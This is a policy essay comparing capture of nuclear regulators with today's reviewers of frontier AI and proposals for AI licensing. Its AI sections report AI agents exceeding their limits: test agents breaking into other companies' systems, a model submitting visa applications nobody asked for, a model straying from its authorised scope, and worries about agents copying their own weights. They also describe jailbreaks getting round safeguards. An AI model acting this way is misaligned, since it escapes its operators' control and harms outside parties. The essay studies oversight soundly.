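One waiver rarely reveals bias, but a large number of decisions might. Counting violations is the simplest approach, but the count depends partly on how careful the inspectors are. NRC inspectors found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, according to GAO. Inspectors report only the violations they notice, so a plant can have a clean record because its inspector was careless.

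*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) addresses this problem using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. Its main models treat violations as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at some average rate. If a plant commits an average of λ violations per inspection period and an inspector notices each with probability *q*, the inspector reports an average of *q*λ. An average of five reported violations could therefore mean that the plant committed ten and the inspector caught half, or that it committed five and the inspector caught them all.

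Comparing inspectors helps to separate how often plants break the rules from how often inspectors notice. Suppose one inspector finds six violations at plant A and three at plant B, while another finds four at A and two at B. Plant B then seems to have half as many violations as plant A, and the second inspector seems to notice two thirds as many as the first. Feinstein also allowed for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next, and used the models to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules, study how inspectors' detection rates varied, and relate undetected violations to abnormal occurrences.

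A study of this kind can show how much a regime depends on who does the inspecting, but it can't explain why one inspector notices less than another. The one who notices less might be inexperienced or overworked, or his managers might prefer him not to look. POGO cites a 1993 report by the NRC's Inspector General in which inspectors said they had been discouraged from finding violations.

Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, tested for industry influence more directly. They proposed that companies use political spending to warn the regulator that they will fight unwelcome decisions politically, which gives an agency with limited staff a reason to inspect other companies instead. In their mathematical model, large donors comply less than small ones but are monitored less, and companies with publicly visible problems reduce their political spending. They compared NRC inspections of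 63 privately operated plants with their parent companies' political spending, and found strong evidence for the prediction about large donors and qualified support for the one about visible problems.

Large donors were less compliant even though the NRC monitored them less, which would tend to hide violations. This doesn't fit the most obvious innocent explanation, that the NRC inspected them less because they ran safer plants, since their compliance should then have been better.

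Other explanations remain possible because the spending was not random. Large companies may give more money, run older or more complicated plants, and employ more lawyers, who alone could make an inspector cautious. Sixty-three plants is also a small sample for separating these influences. Still, the study offers some evidence that the industry acted deliberately and affected enforcement. Carpenter and Moss's test requires such evidence, and the Kemeny Commission mostly failed to find it. But the study covers how often inspectors looked, not whether the NRC approved plants it should have refused.

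*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examines how plant owners' incentives affect safety. After several US states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The paper compares changes in safety measures at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at the reactors utilities kept, so that improvements shared by all plants, such as those from a new NRC rule, are not attributed to the sales. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

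The NRC regulated both groups, so the difference is more likely to come from the owners than from the regulator. An owner who sells power at market prices loses income whenever the reactor breaks down, and may therefore take better care of it. This result is evidence against the idea that only strict regulation keeps a profit-seeking company from having an accident. But the buyers may have chosen plants that were about to improve anyway. Ordinary mishaps are also an uncertain guide to meltdowns, since Fukushima Daiichi could have had an excellent record of routine operation and still flooded.

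Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) is relevant to the promotional duty because it compares American regulators that have other jobs with those that only regulate. It finds that regulators with other jobs tend to perform worse. One of its main cases is the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore oil fields, collected the government's royalties and regulated drilling safety until the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. Carrigan warns against assuming that splitting such an agency will fix its problems. The comparison can't easily distinguish the effect of having several jobs from the effect of having difficult ones, since legislators may combine jobs precisely when they are hard to separate.

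These studies don't test most of the seven features. Every American plant had the same regulator, with the same deferral categories and powers of sanction, so comparing plants can't show what would have happened without those features. Comparing countries could, but few countries have large nuclear industries, and those that do differ in many other ways.

### Regimes with the same features and no known failure

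Anyone who looks closely at two regulators after two disasters will find faults in both, but might find just as many at regulators that never had a disaster. With seven features and two accidents, it is easy to find a pattern that means little.

Some regimes had several of these features and avoided a comparable accident. France built most of its reactors under the promotional arrangement that Devanney praises. Fuel melted in gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980, but France has had no accident like Fukushima. In the United States, the NRC kept its large backlog of generic issues and its modest fines through the 1980s, but no American reactor has melted down since 1979. In Japan, the Onagawa plant had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi and survived the same tsunami.

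These features don't make a disaster inevitable, but a clean record is weak evidence that they are harmless, because meltdowns are rare even under a bad regime. Suppose a bad regime triples the rate of meltdowns from 1 to 3 per 10,000 reactor-years. A country that runs 50 reactors for 30 years (1,500 reactor-years) has an 86 per cent chance of no meltdown under the good regime (e^(−0.15)) and a 64 per cent chance under the bad one (e^(−0.45)), so most such countries would have a clean record even under the bad regime.

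American aviation is a more informative comparison because aircraft accidents are more common than nuclear accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote air travel until 1996, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. Flying still became far safer, because investigators had enough crashes and near misses to keep finding faults and the regulator could learn from its mistakes. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and official inquiries criticised the delegation of certification work. Dependence on the applicant seems less dangerous where accidents expose errors early, although aviation regulation still failed in the case of the 737 MAX.

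The Soviet Union had no private nuclear companies that could capture its regulators. After fuel melted at the Leningrad plant in 1975, officials kept the details from operators of other reactors of the same type, including those at Chernobyl, where one exploded in 1986. This supports the claim that secrecy can do harm without capture by private companies, although Chernobyl is another case people study because it ended badly.

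The best answer to the charge of hindsight is that official reviewers found fault with both regulators beforehand. GAO had criticised the NRC's inspections and fines before Three Mile Island, and the IAEA's reviewers had noted the gap in Japan's severe-accident rules four years before Fukushima. Both were examining the regulators at the time, so their criticisms deserve more weight than those of critics in general, who give many warnings and tend to be remembered for the ones that came true.

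The claim that late review lets an approval regime fail has less support of this kind. Simple arithmetic can show how it would happen, but the Kemeny Commission raised the problem only after the Three Mile Island accident and gave no example from Unit 2.

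## Whether today's reviewers of frontier AI share those features

No public body in the United States, Britain or the EU licenses frontier AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. Several bodies test the models, but in late 2026 none had a standing legal power to block a model's release. Comparing them with the nuclear regulators therefore means considering what kind of regulators they would be if they had that power.

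The main reviewers are:

- *CAISSI*, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the US Commerce Department. Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". It tests models that developers agree to share.
- *The National Security Agency* (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. It decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", which its developer may then show to the government before release.
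- *The UK AI Security Institute*, part of the British technology ministry, which also tests models by agreement with their developers.
- *The EU AI Office*, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, fine their developers and have a model withdrawn from the market.
- *Auditors.* Six companies promised the White House in September that they would hire external ones. Illinois's SB 315 also turns to auditors, as do two California bills. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify models, and AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with the state.
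- *Evaluators inside companies.* Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outsiders work within the company and check its safety practices.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model comes closest to a veto, but it applies to models that are already on the market.

### The licence that Washington improvised

President Trump set up the NSA's review on 2 June 2026 through the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

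Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed something very like a licence on Anthropic. The company had just launched Claude Fable 5, a restricted public version of a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model look for software flaws, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Commerce then ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

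Commerce did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the order most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to bar every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

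The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 could still go only to American organisations the government had approved. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol in much the same way, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

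So for a few weeks an American official was approving models, and developers had no published standard showing what would satisfy him. This is probably the best available evidence of how an American regulator with the power to approve models might behave, but it isn't very good evidence, because officials improvising in an emergency may act quite differently from an agency with a statute and a settled staff.

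### Reviewers whose governments want to win

The US, the UK and the EU all put their AI reviewers inside bodies that also promote AI. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose purpose is to help American business. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a ministry that wants companies to adopt AI, and the EU AI Office is supposed to encourage European AI as well as police it. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was similarly part of METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

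The promotional aim is most explicit in Washington. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders answer to him and his chief of staff, to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The Justice Department has its own task force, which will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It can also ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI and before they bring charges.

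CAISI may be losing what distance it had from the White House. In November 2026, two former officials told reporters that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, which is possible, since it has little of either.

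The June order is evidence that promoters are not always lenient. Commerce took the newest products of a leading American company off the market for almost three weeks, and critics complained that this gave Chinese competitors time to catch up. NISA did nothing comparable before 2011. But Commerce acted because it feared foreign hackers. A department that is strict about national security could still be relaxed about a model that misleads its users or ignores its operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes federal policy as moving in that direction, from safety towards security.

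### Access on the developer's terms

A utility could not get a licence without sending the NRC a safety analysis, however selective, whereas an AI developer in the United States can decline to send the government anything. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out of it. The earlier agreements gave CAISI's parent institute access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but they did not cover some frontier developers.

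Private evaluators are in an even weaker position. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI praise them, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to please the company. The EU is an exception, because the Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

Reviewers also need enough staff to use the access they get. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of what its British counterpart gets, while the NRC spends more than $900 million. If six developers each released a major model every two months, there would be 36 models a year, and CAISSI could spend about $280,000 on each if it did nothing else. If each review took the full 30 days, about three would be under way at any time (36 × 30/365). A team on that budget would have to accept many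 of the developers' claims without checking them, and NISA's experience suggests that it would postpone the work that troubled developers most.

In one respect, AI reviewers depend less on the developer than nuclear regulators did. Only TEPCO could run Fukushima Daiichi, but thousands of outsiders can test a model once they have access to it. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security reports that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. Anyone with access to those models could have checked the second claim more easily than an outsider could have checked TEPCO's seismic calculations.

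Outside testing also has dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into other companies' systems. Several developers had relied on the same outside evaluator, Irregular, whose tests let models reach real companies. When developers share an evaluator, one badly built test can fail for all of them at once.

### Who writes the tests

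NISA relied on the nuclear industry to write its tsunami method, but the American government does not rely on AI companies to write its hacking tests. The NSA runs the benchmarking, sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes if it both sets the standard and applies it.

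That is a fair reason to worry about errors, but not much of a reason to worry about capture. The NRC also wrote the rules it applied, and an intelligence agency has less reason than most agencies to please a software company. The test's narrowness seems a bigger problem. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a nerve agent would not be a "covered frontier model", so it would not get the 30-day review.

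CAISSI worked with a company, Scale AI, to build a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, under a partnership that began in 2025. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions accurately, and the best model about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. These results are unflattering to the industry, so there is no sign that Scale was lenient with anyone.

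Still, Scale has made much of its money by supplying training data to AI developers, and Meta, which has signed the White House accord, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. A regulator that used DualChem to approve models would be using a test from a firm with a stake in the outcome. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving some of this work to federally funded research centres, whose contracts restrict outside business, so they don't depend on developers for money. This would take some extra time but would address the conflict of interest directly.

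### Reviews that come after training

The American 30-day window opens when a developer is ready to share a model with trusted partners, after it has paid for most of the training. The NRC's full review of Unit 2 also came after most of the money had been spent. The EU asks for notice earlier. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, so in principle officials can start asking questions before the money is spent.

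Late review may do less harm with frontier AI than it did with reactors. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already paid to train the model. But OpenAI made the decision itself and had an earlier Astra model on sale, so the case doesn't show what a developer would do if a reviewer asked it to abandon its only new product.

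Some fixes are also cheap even at the last minute. Anthropic took less than three weeks to deal with the hole in Fable 5, adding a safeguard that blocks the dangerous requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. But the safeguard leaves the ability in place and tries to stop people from reaching it, and Anthropic called it "probably impossible" to make a model fully proof against such tricks. If the fault were in the model's aims, the developer might have to retrain it, and a late review would then be expensive, as it was for nuclear plants.

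A 25-month review takes up about 5 per cent of a reactor's 40-year licence. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of its commercial life, so we can expect developers to press hard for speed.

A harder problem is that a review before release may come too late to prevent harm. A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, whereas a reactor can't melt down before it is fuelled. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts that in October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. Nobody processed the applications, and they did little harm, but an agency that reviewed only finished models could not have stopped them.

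Three federal agencies, including the NSA and CAISI's parent institute, have since published ten practices for handling such incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary. The agencies recommend assessing the risk before each run but let the company's own leadership decide when to start or resume.

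### What developers can put off

Jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are the obvious AI counterpart to the NRC's "generic issues". Every developer has this problem and releases models anyway.

In June, Commerce stopped Anthropic's models because of a problem that the company called common, which is the opposite of how the NRC used to treat common problems. That avoids the NRC's mistake but raises a question of fairness, since Commerce never explained why it chose Anthropic. Just Security mentions speculation that the administration was targeting the company, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. A published rule about jailbreaks would have made it easier for Commerce to answer that speculation. It would also have made it harder to target Anthropic, if that is what happened.

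The White House accord leaves rather more for later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits that the companies agreed to adopt in the single-page document. In early December they set some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee "will aim" to review compliance by that January date. These deadlines are firmer than those the NRC set for most of its generic issues, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses them can go on releasing models.

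Unlike Japan's regulators, American officials have so far been willing to reopen a decision. Commerce stopped Fable 5 within days of its launch. When it lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that the department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. A letter like that would have helped NISA when TEPCO's re-check was late. Reopening the decision was easier for Commerce because it had never approved Fable 5 before June and had no earlier judgement to defend. An agency that had certified the model as safe might have been slower to believe Amazon.

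### What the public can see

The American reviewers most resemble NISA in their secrecy. CAISSI has stopped publishing its evaluations of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework that month but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The NSA's benchmark and the threshold are both classified. Nobody has published criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to the most capable models.

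Some of this is sensible. A detailed account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them any safer. Scale kept DualChem's questions private for that reason but published the scores, and CAISSI could presumably do the same.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, complained to the Associated Press that the officials making these decisions do not explain them in public. His complaint applies most strongly to the June order. Anthropic gave its own account of the danger and the remedy, but the government said little about either, so outsiders could not tell whether Commerce had been too harsh in imposing the controls or too easily satisfied in lifting them.

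In some ways, developers have been more open than the utilities were. TEPCO faked inspection records for years, whereas Anthropic published a report on its agents' unauthorised activity, although the report did not name the affected systems. But a company that discloses its own failures still chooses the wording and timing, and outsiders learn only about the incidents it noticed.

### Penalties that are tiny or enormous

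After Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, the White House told AI companies that they have an obligation to report and fix security incidents. Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalty for a company that doesn't report an incident. The obligation may still do some good, since large companies dislike being caught breaking one. But a developer, like a utility, has reasons not to look too closely for faults it would have to report.

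Where the law sets fines, they vary a lot. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, caps fines at $1 million per violation for the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The EU's fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue.

Commerce's order was much heavier than most fines because it removed two products completely. It worked in that Anthropic complied at once, although it disputed how serious the flaw was. But American reviewers of AI have almost no options between a request and a shutdown. Officials may not want to use such a large penalty for an ordinary violation, and a developer may reasonably bet that they won't. The NRC had the same difficulty with shutdown orders, as at Davis-Besse.

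### People who have worked on both sides

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the body that became CAISSI, later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the British institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until earlier in 2026, came from venture capital, as did Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. These few examples don't show how common such moves are, and none is evidence that anyone favoured a developer.

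A competent reviewer would also be hard to staff without people who know the industry from inside, and Pigford thought the NRC had too few of them. Few people have trained a frontier model, and nearly all of them did so at a handful of companies. A long ban on moving between those companies and the reviewer would protect the reviewer's independence but might leave it unable to understand what it reviews.

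CAISI's more immediate difficulty is keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since then. Without a permanent director, CAISI is in a poor position to tell a large company that its product isn't ready.

### How models differ from reactors

About 40 utilities were running American reactors in 1979. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. With so few applicants, each matters a great deal to the government, and refusing one would look like a judgement on the country's prospects in AI. Having so few companies could also encourage them to police one another, as the utilities did through INPO. One company's trouble already spread to another in June, when limits on OpenAI's models followed the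 alarm over Anthropic's. By August OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISSI more money, perhaps because it wanted better supervision of its rivals, or simply because it preferred a small technical centre to an unpredictable Commerce Secretary.

Developers release new models weeks or months apart, whereas a utility might build one reactor in a decade. Reviewers therefore get many more chances to learn from their mistakes, as aviation regulators did. But they have less time to use what they learn, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. A new pump usually behaves like earlier pumps of the same design, but a model trained with a new method may have abilities that nobody tested for because no earlier model had them.

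Frontier AI also has no agreed design basis, whereas the NRC and its applicants had one to argue about. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. He said that checking whether the agent booked the right flight isn't enough, because it may have made a serious mistake in the process.

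The October practices make a start by defining a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the limits its operator set. They also include a near-miss category, which the NRC could have used for Davis-Besse in 1977. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies count the action as instructed, and it falls under the ordinary rules for cybersecurity. Three Mile Island is a reason to be somewhat wary of such divisions, since each of two valves there went unexamined because of the other. A company would need to make sure that its safety and security teams didn't each leave the same event to the other.

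Finally, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. A mistaken approval is then less serious than it would be for a reactor, as long as somebody notices the problem before it does much harm. This doesn't work once the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are outside the developer's control. Some developers publish them, and then anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. The October practices also express concern that an agent could copy its own weights elsewhere. For a model with public weights, Lutnick's right to reimpose a licence would have very little effect, and a review after release could only warn people about what they had already downloaded.

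## Whether AI reviewers should be given the power to approve

Reviewers of frontier AI can test models, and the European Commission can have a model withdrawn, but developers don't need approval from either to release one. People who have considered giving reviewers the power to approve releases disagree mostly about capture. Some expect large developers or other interests to take over an approving regulator, and would rather rely on private certifiers or the courts. Others think careful design can keep capture within tolerable limits. Still others point out that the industry already influences AI policy heavily without an approving regulator to capture, so refusing to create one protects nobody.

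### The case against a central regulator

Dickinson thinks regulation drifts fastest towards an industry's preferences when technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. He cites Thomas Metcalf, who argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that these conditions make AI regulation unusually susceptible to capture. Nuclear regulators came to depend on the companies they regulated even though reactor designs changed slowly.

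Requiring approval can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose getting one model approved costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and delay. That would be 0.1% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $40 million. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory of capture to AI. The name comes from Baptists who wanted alcohol sales banned on Sundays and bootleggers who profited from the ban. The institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The bootleggers would presumably be the large developers, which can afford to comply.

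Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that officials tend to defer to firms whose technology they struggle to understand. But he notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and he worries more about groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A single regulator would give them all one place to lobby for restrictions. They might ask it to require a licensed lawyer to check any legal advice from a model. That would harm the public, but it would not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because it would also harm the regulated industry.

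Governments may use the power of approval for their own ends. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system for frontier AI, warns that a powerful regulator could demand backdoors or punish developers that have lost political favour. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June makes this easier to imagine, although nobody has shown that the order was politically motivated.

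Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would instead license several private bodies to set standards and certify developers that choose to join. A certifier would audit each developer once a year. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm that users did with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission found that a certifier had ignored violations, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer that body had certified would immediately lose this protection. Ball hopes this would stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

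Revoking a certifier's licence may be too severe a penalty to use. If one certifier covered four of the six largest developers, revocation would expose all four to lawsuits on the same day, and the commission might look for a compromise, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. The scheme also gives developers little incentive to prevent the incidents that caused alarm in 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems during the developers' own tests, and Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers. A certifier could still require safer testing, but only from developers that wanted the protection for other reasons.

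A simpler alternative is to let victims sue. Courts are harder to capture than agencies, because a company can lobby an agency for years but faces a different judge and jury in each case. Ball thinks courts are the wrong place to deal with misuse. He argues that nobody sues the telephone company when a fraudster uses the phone, and that only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches the victims. He also objects to judges and juries with no expertise writing the first real safety standards for AI.

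The Fukushima accident gives another reason for doubt. Japanese law made TEPCO liable for nuclear damage without limit, whether or not it was at fault, and the company still put off building a sea wall. Liability deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $50 billion could pay for at most a tenth of $500 billion in damage.

### Supervisors who stay with one company

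Bank supervision suggests how officials could learn more about the companies they judge. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They read regular reports all year and occasionally examine one subject in depth.

Peter Wills has proposed similar supervision for frontier AI developers, in which supervisors could forbid, delay, change or reverse a release. They would start by checking how a developer manages risk. If a safety test gave a surprising result, they could ask for the logs or repeat the test themselves. They could also do this during training, before the developer has spent its whole training budget.

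The cost would be modest. Assigning 20 supervisors to each of six developers would take 120 people. At $400,000 per person, including overheads, they would cost $48 million a year, nearly five times the budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre but only about a twentieth of the NRC's.

Capture is a bigger problem in supervision than in most kinds of regulation. Supervisors choose what to investigate and how hard to press, they promise confidentiality in return for cooperation, and they spend years among well-paid people whom they may come to want to impress. Wills would move supervisors to another company at least every five years and make them wait several years before taking a job with a company they had supervised. He would also have them examine the same question at several companies at once, which makes an unusually lenient team easier to spot.

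These measures help only if supervisors act on what they find. Federal Reserve supervisors knew of serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time. Training could have helped the NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse, who saw the boric acid deposits but didn't know what they meant. The bank's supervisors already understood the problem and needed deadlines they were willing to enforce.

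### Private regulators that developers must hire

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026), like Ball, want private bodies to do the daily work of regulation, but they would require every developer to hire one, including Anthropic, which Clark co-founded. The government would decide what outcome it wanted and license private regulators that could show they achieved it. Developers could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator. Any regulator that missed the government's target could lose its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency.

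Hadfield and Clark's main example is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license companies whose methods gave "high confidence" that attackers could not get such help from the model. They expect the fees to attract investors and engineers who would never work for a government agency.

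Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator could be captured through its income, and point to the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight when they failed before the 2008 financial crisis. They hope rival regulators would report one another for cheating, and note that officials would have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies.

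That advantage disappears at the frontier, where there are few developers. If five private regulators shared six developers, most would have a single customer and would lose their whole income if they offended it. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers, and six doesn't seem much better.

Developers could also offer regulators very large rewards for leniency. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the incentives of private regulators, warns that rewards from a company racing to be first could outweigh anything the government offers. If a month's lead were worth $500 million to a developer, it could promise a regulator that earns $10 million a year future contracts worth twenty years' income and still keep most of the gain. The paper argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than one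 public body, but its model does not include capture.

Measuring outcomes is even harder. A government can count the crashes of self-driving cars and drop a regulator whose customers' cars crash too often. This wouldn't work for biological attacks, because there would probably be none for years even under a bad regulator. The expert panel would have to judge the tests instead, and it would learn about them mostly from the companies that sell them. Officials would then depend on the private regulator much as NISA depended on the utilities.

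*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, suggests involving several countries. It describes a scheme in which several governments recognise the same private audits of medical-device makers, so an auditor that captured one government would still have to satisfy the others. This should protect against bribery and political pressure, but it would protect less against mistaken beliefs that the governments share. TEPCO's assumption that power would soon return, for example, was in line with practice in most of the world.

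### Influence without an approving regulator

The argument that withholding power doesn't prevent capture rests on studies of how companies influence AI policy now. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked 17 experts on American AI policy what outcomes would count as capture, which companies had influence, and how those companies used it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, nine the management of information, seven companies' prestige, and seven the media. The experts were mainly worried that AI would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

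None of these channels requires an approving regulator, which supports the argument. But the numbers only show how many experts mentioned each channel and don't measure how well it works. Seventeen people who study AI policy may also share assumptions, as nuclear engineers did.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and found 249 cases. This is a useful catalogue of methods, but journalists write more about lobbying when it is conspicuous, and an article about a company asking for a weaker rule doesn't show that the company got it.

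Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one channel of capture directly. US agencies ask the public to comment on possible rules, and Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm the agencies with technical material. The researchers counted the evidence cited in each of 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses.

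This is good evidence that companies are not winning by citing more research in their comments. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's theory as a whole, because the researchers removed reports attached as supplements, where a flood of material would probably be. They also studied what agencies received, not whether it changed any rule. Tran and colleagues say that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. In any case, a regulator with the power to approve would get most of its evidence from the developer's own application, as the NRC did from the utilities.

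Even if companies already have great influence, giving a reviewer the power to approve could make things worse. Suppose that without review, developers would release ten dangerous models over several years. A partly captured regulator that stopped 30 per cent of them would let through seven, which is an improvement. But if developers tested less carefully because they expected the regulator to catch their mistakes, they might submit fifteen, and ten or eleven would get through, more than with no review. Capture would then have gone from weak to strong in Carpenter and Moss's terms, even though the regulator still stopped 30 per cent of dangerous models.

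Approval can also make lawsuits against developers harder to win. Ball notes that many American states give companies a defence if a federal regulator approved their product. A captured regulator could therefore protect a developer from lawsuits by people it harmed, as well as from stricter rules. The law creating the regulator could avoid this by stating that approval is no defence in a lawsuit, though developers would surely object.

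### Which nuclear safeguards would transfer

Those who think design can limit capture can borrow from the reforms that followed the nuclear accidents.

| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses | What it would need for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating resident inspectors | Dependence on the company's own account | Spare staff who can learn another developer's systems quickly |
| Barring staff from returning to posts that promote the industry | Promotional duty | A reviewer outside the promoting department, large enough to offer a career |
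| Public minutes of meetings with companies | Secrecy | A way to publish the reasons for a decision without dangerous technical details |
| A separate accident investigator | Dependence on the company's account; reluctance to reopen approvals | A legal right to see logs, and a duty on developers to keep them |
| Oversight by the legislature | Problems that officials defer and never finish | Expert staff, and legislators who stay interested between accidents |

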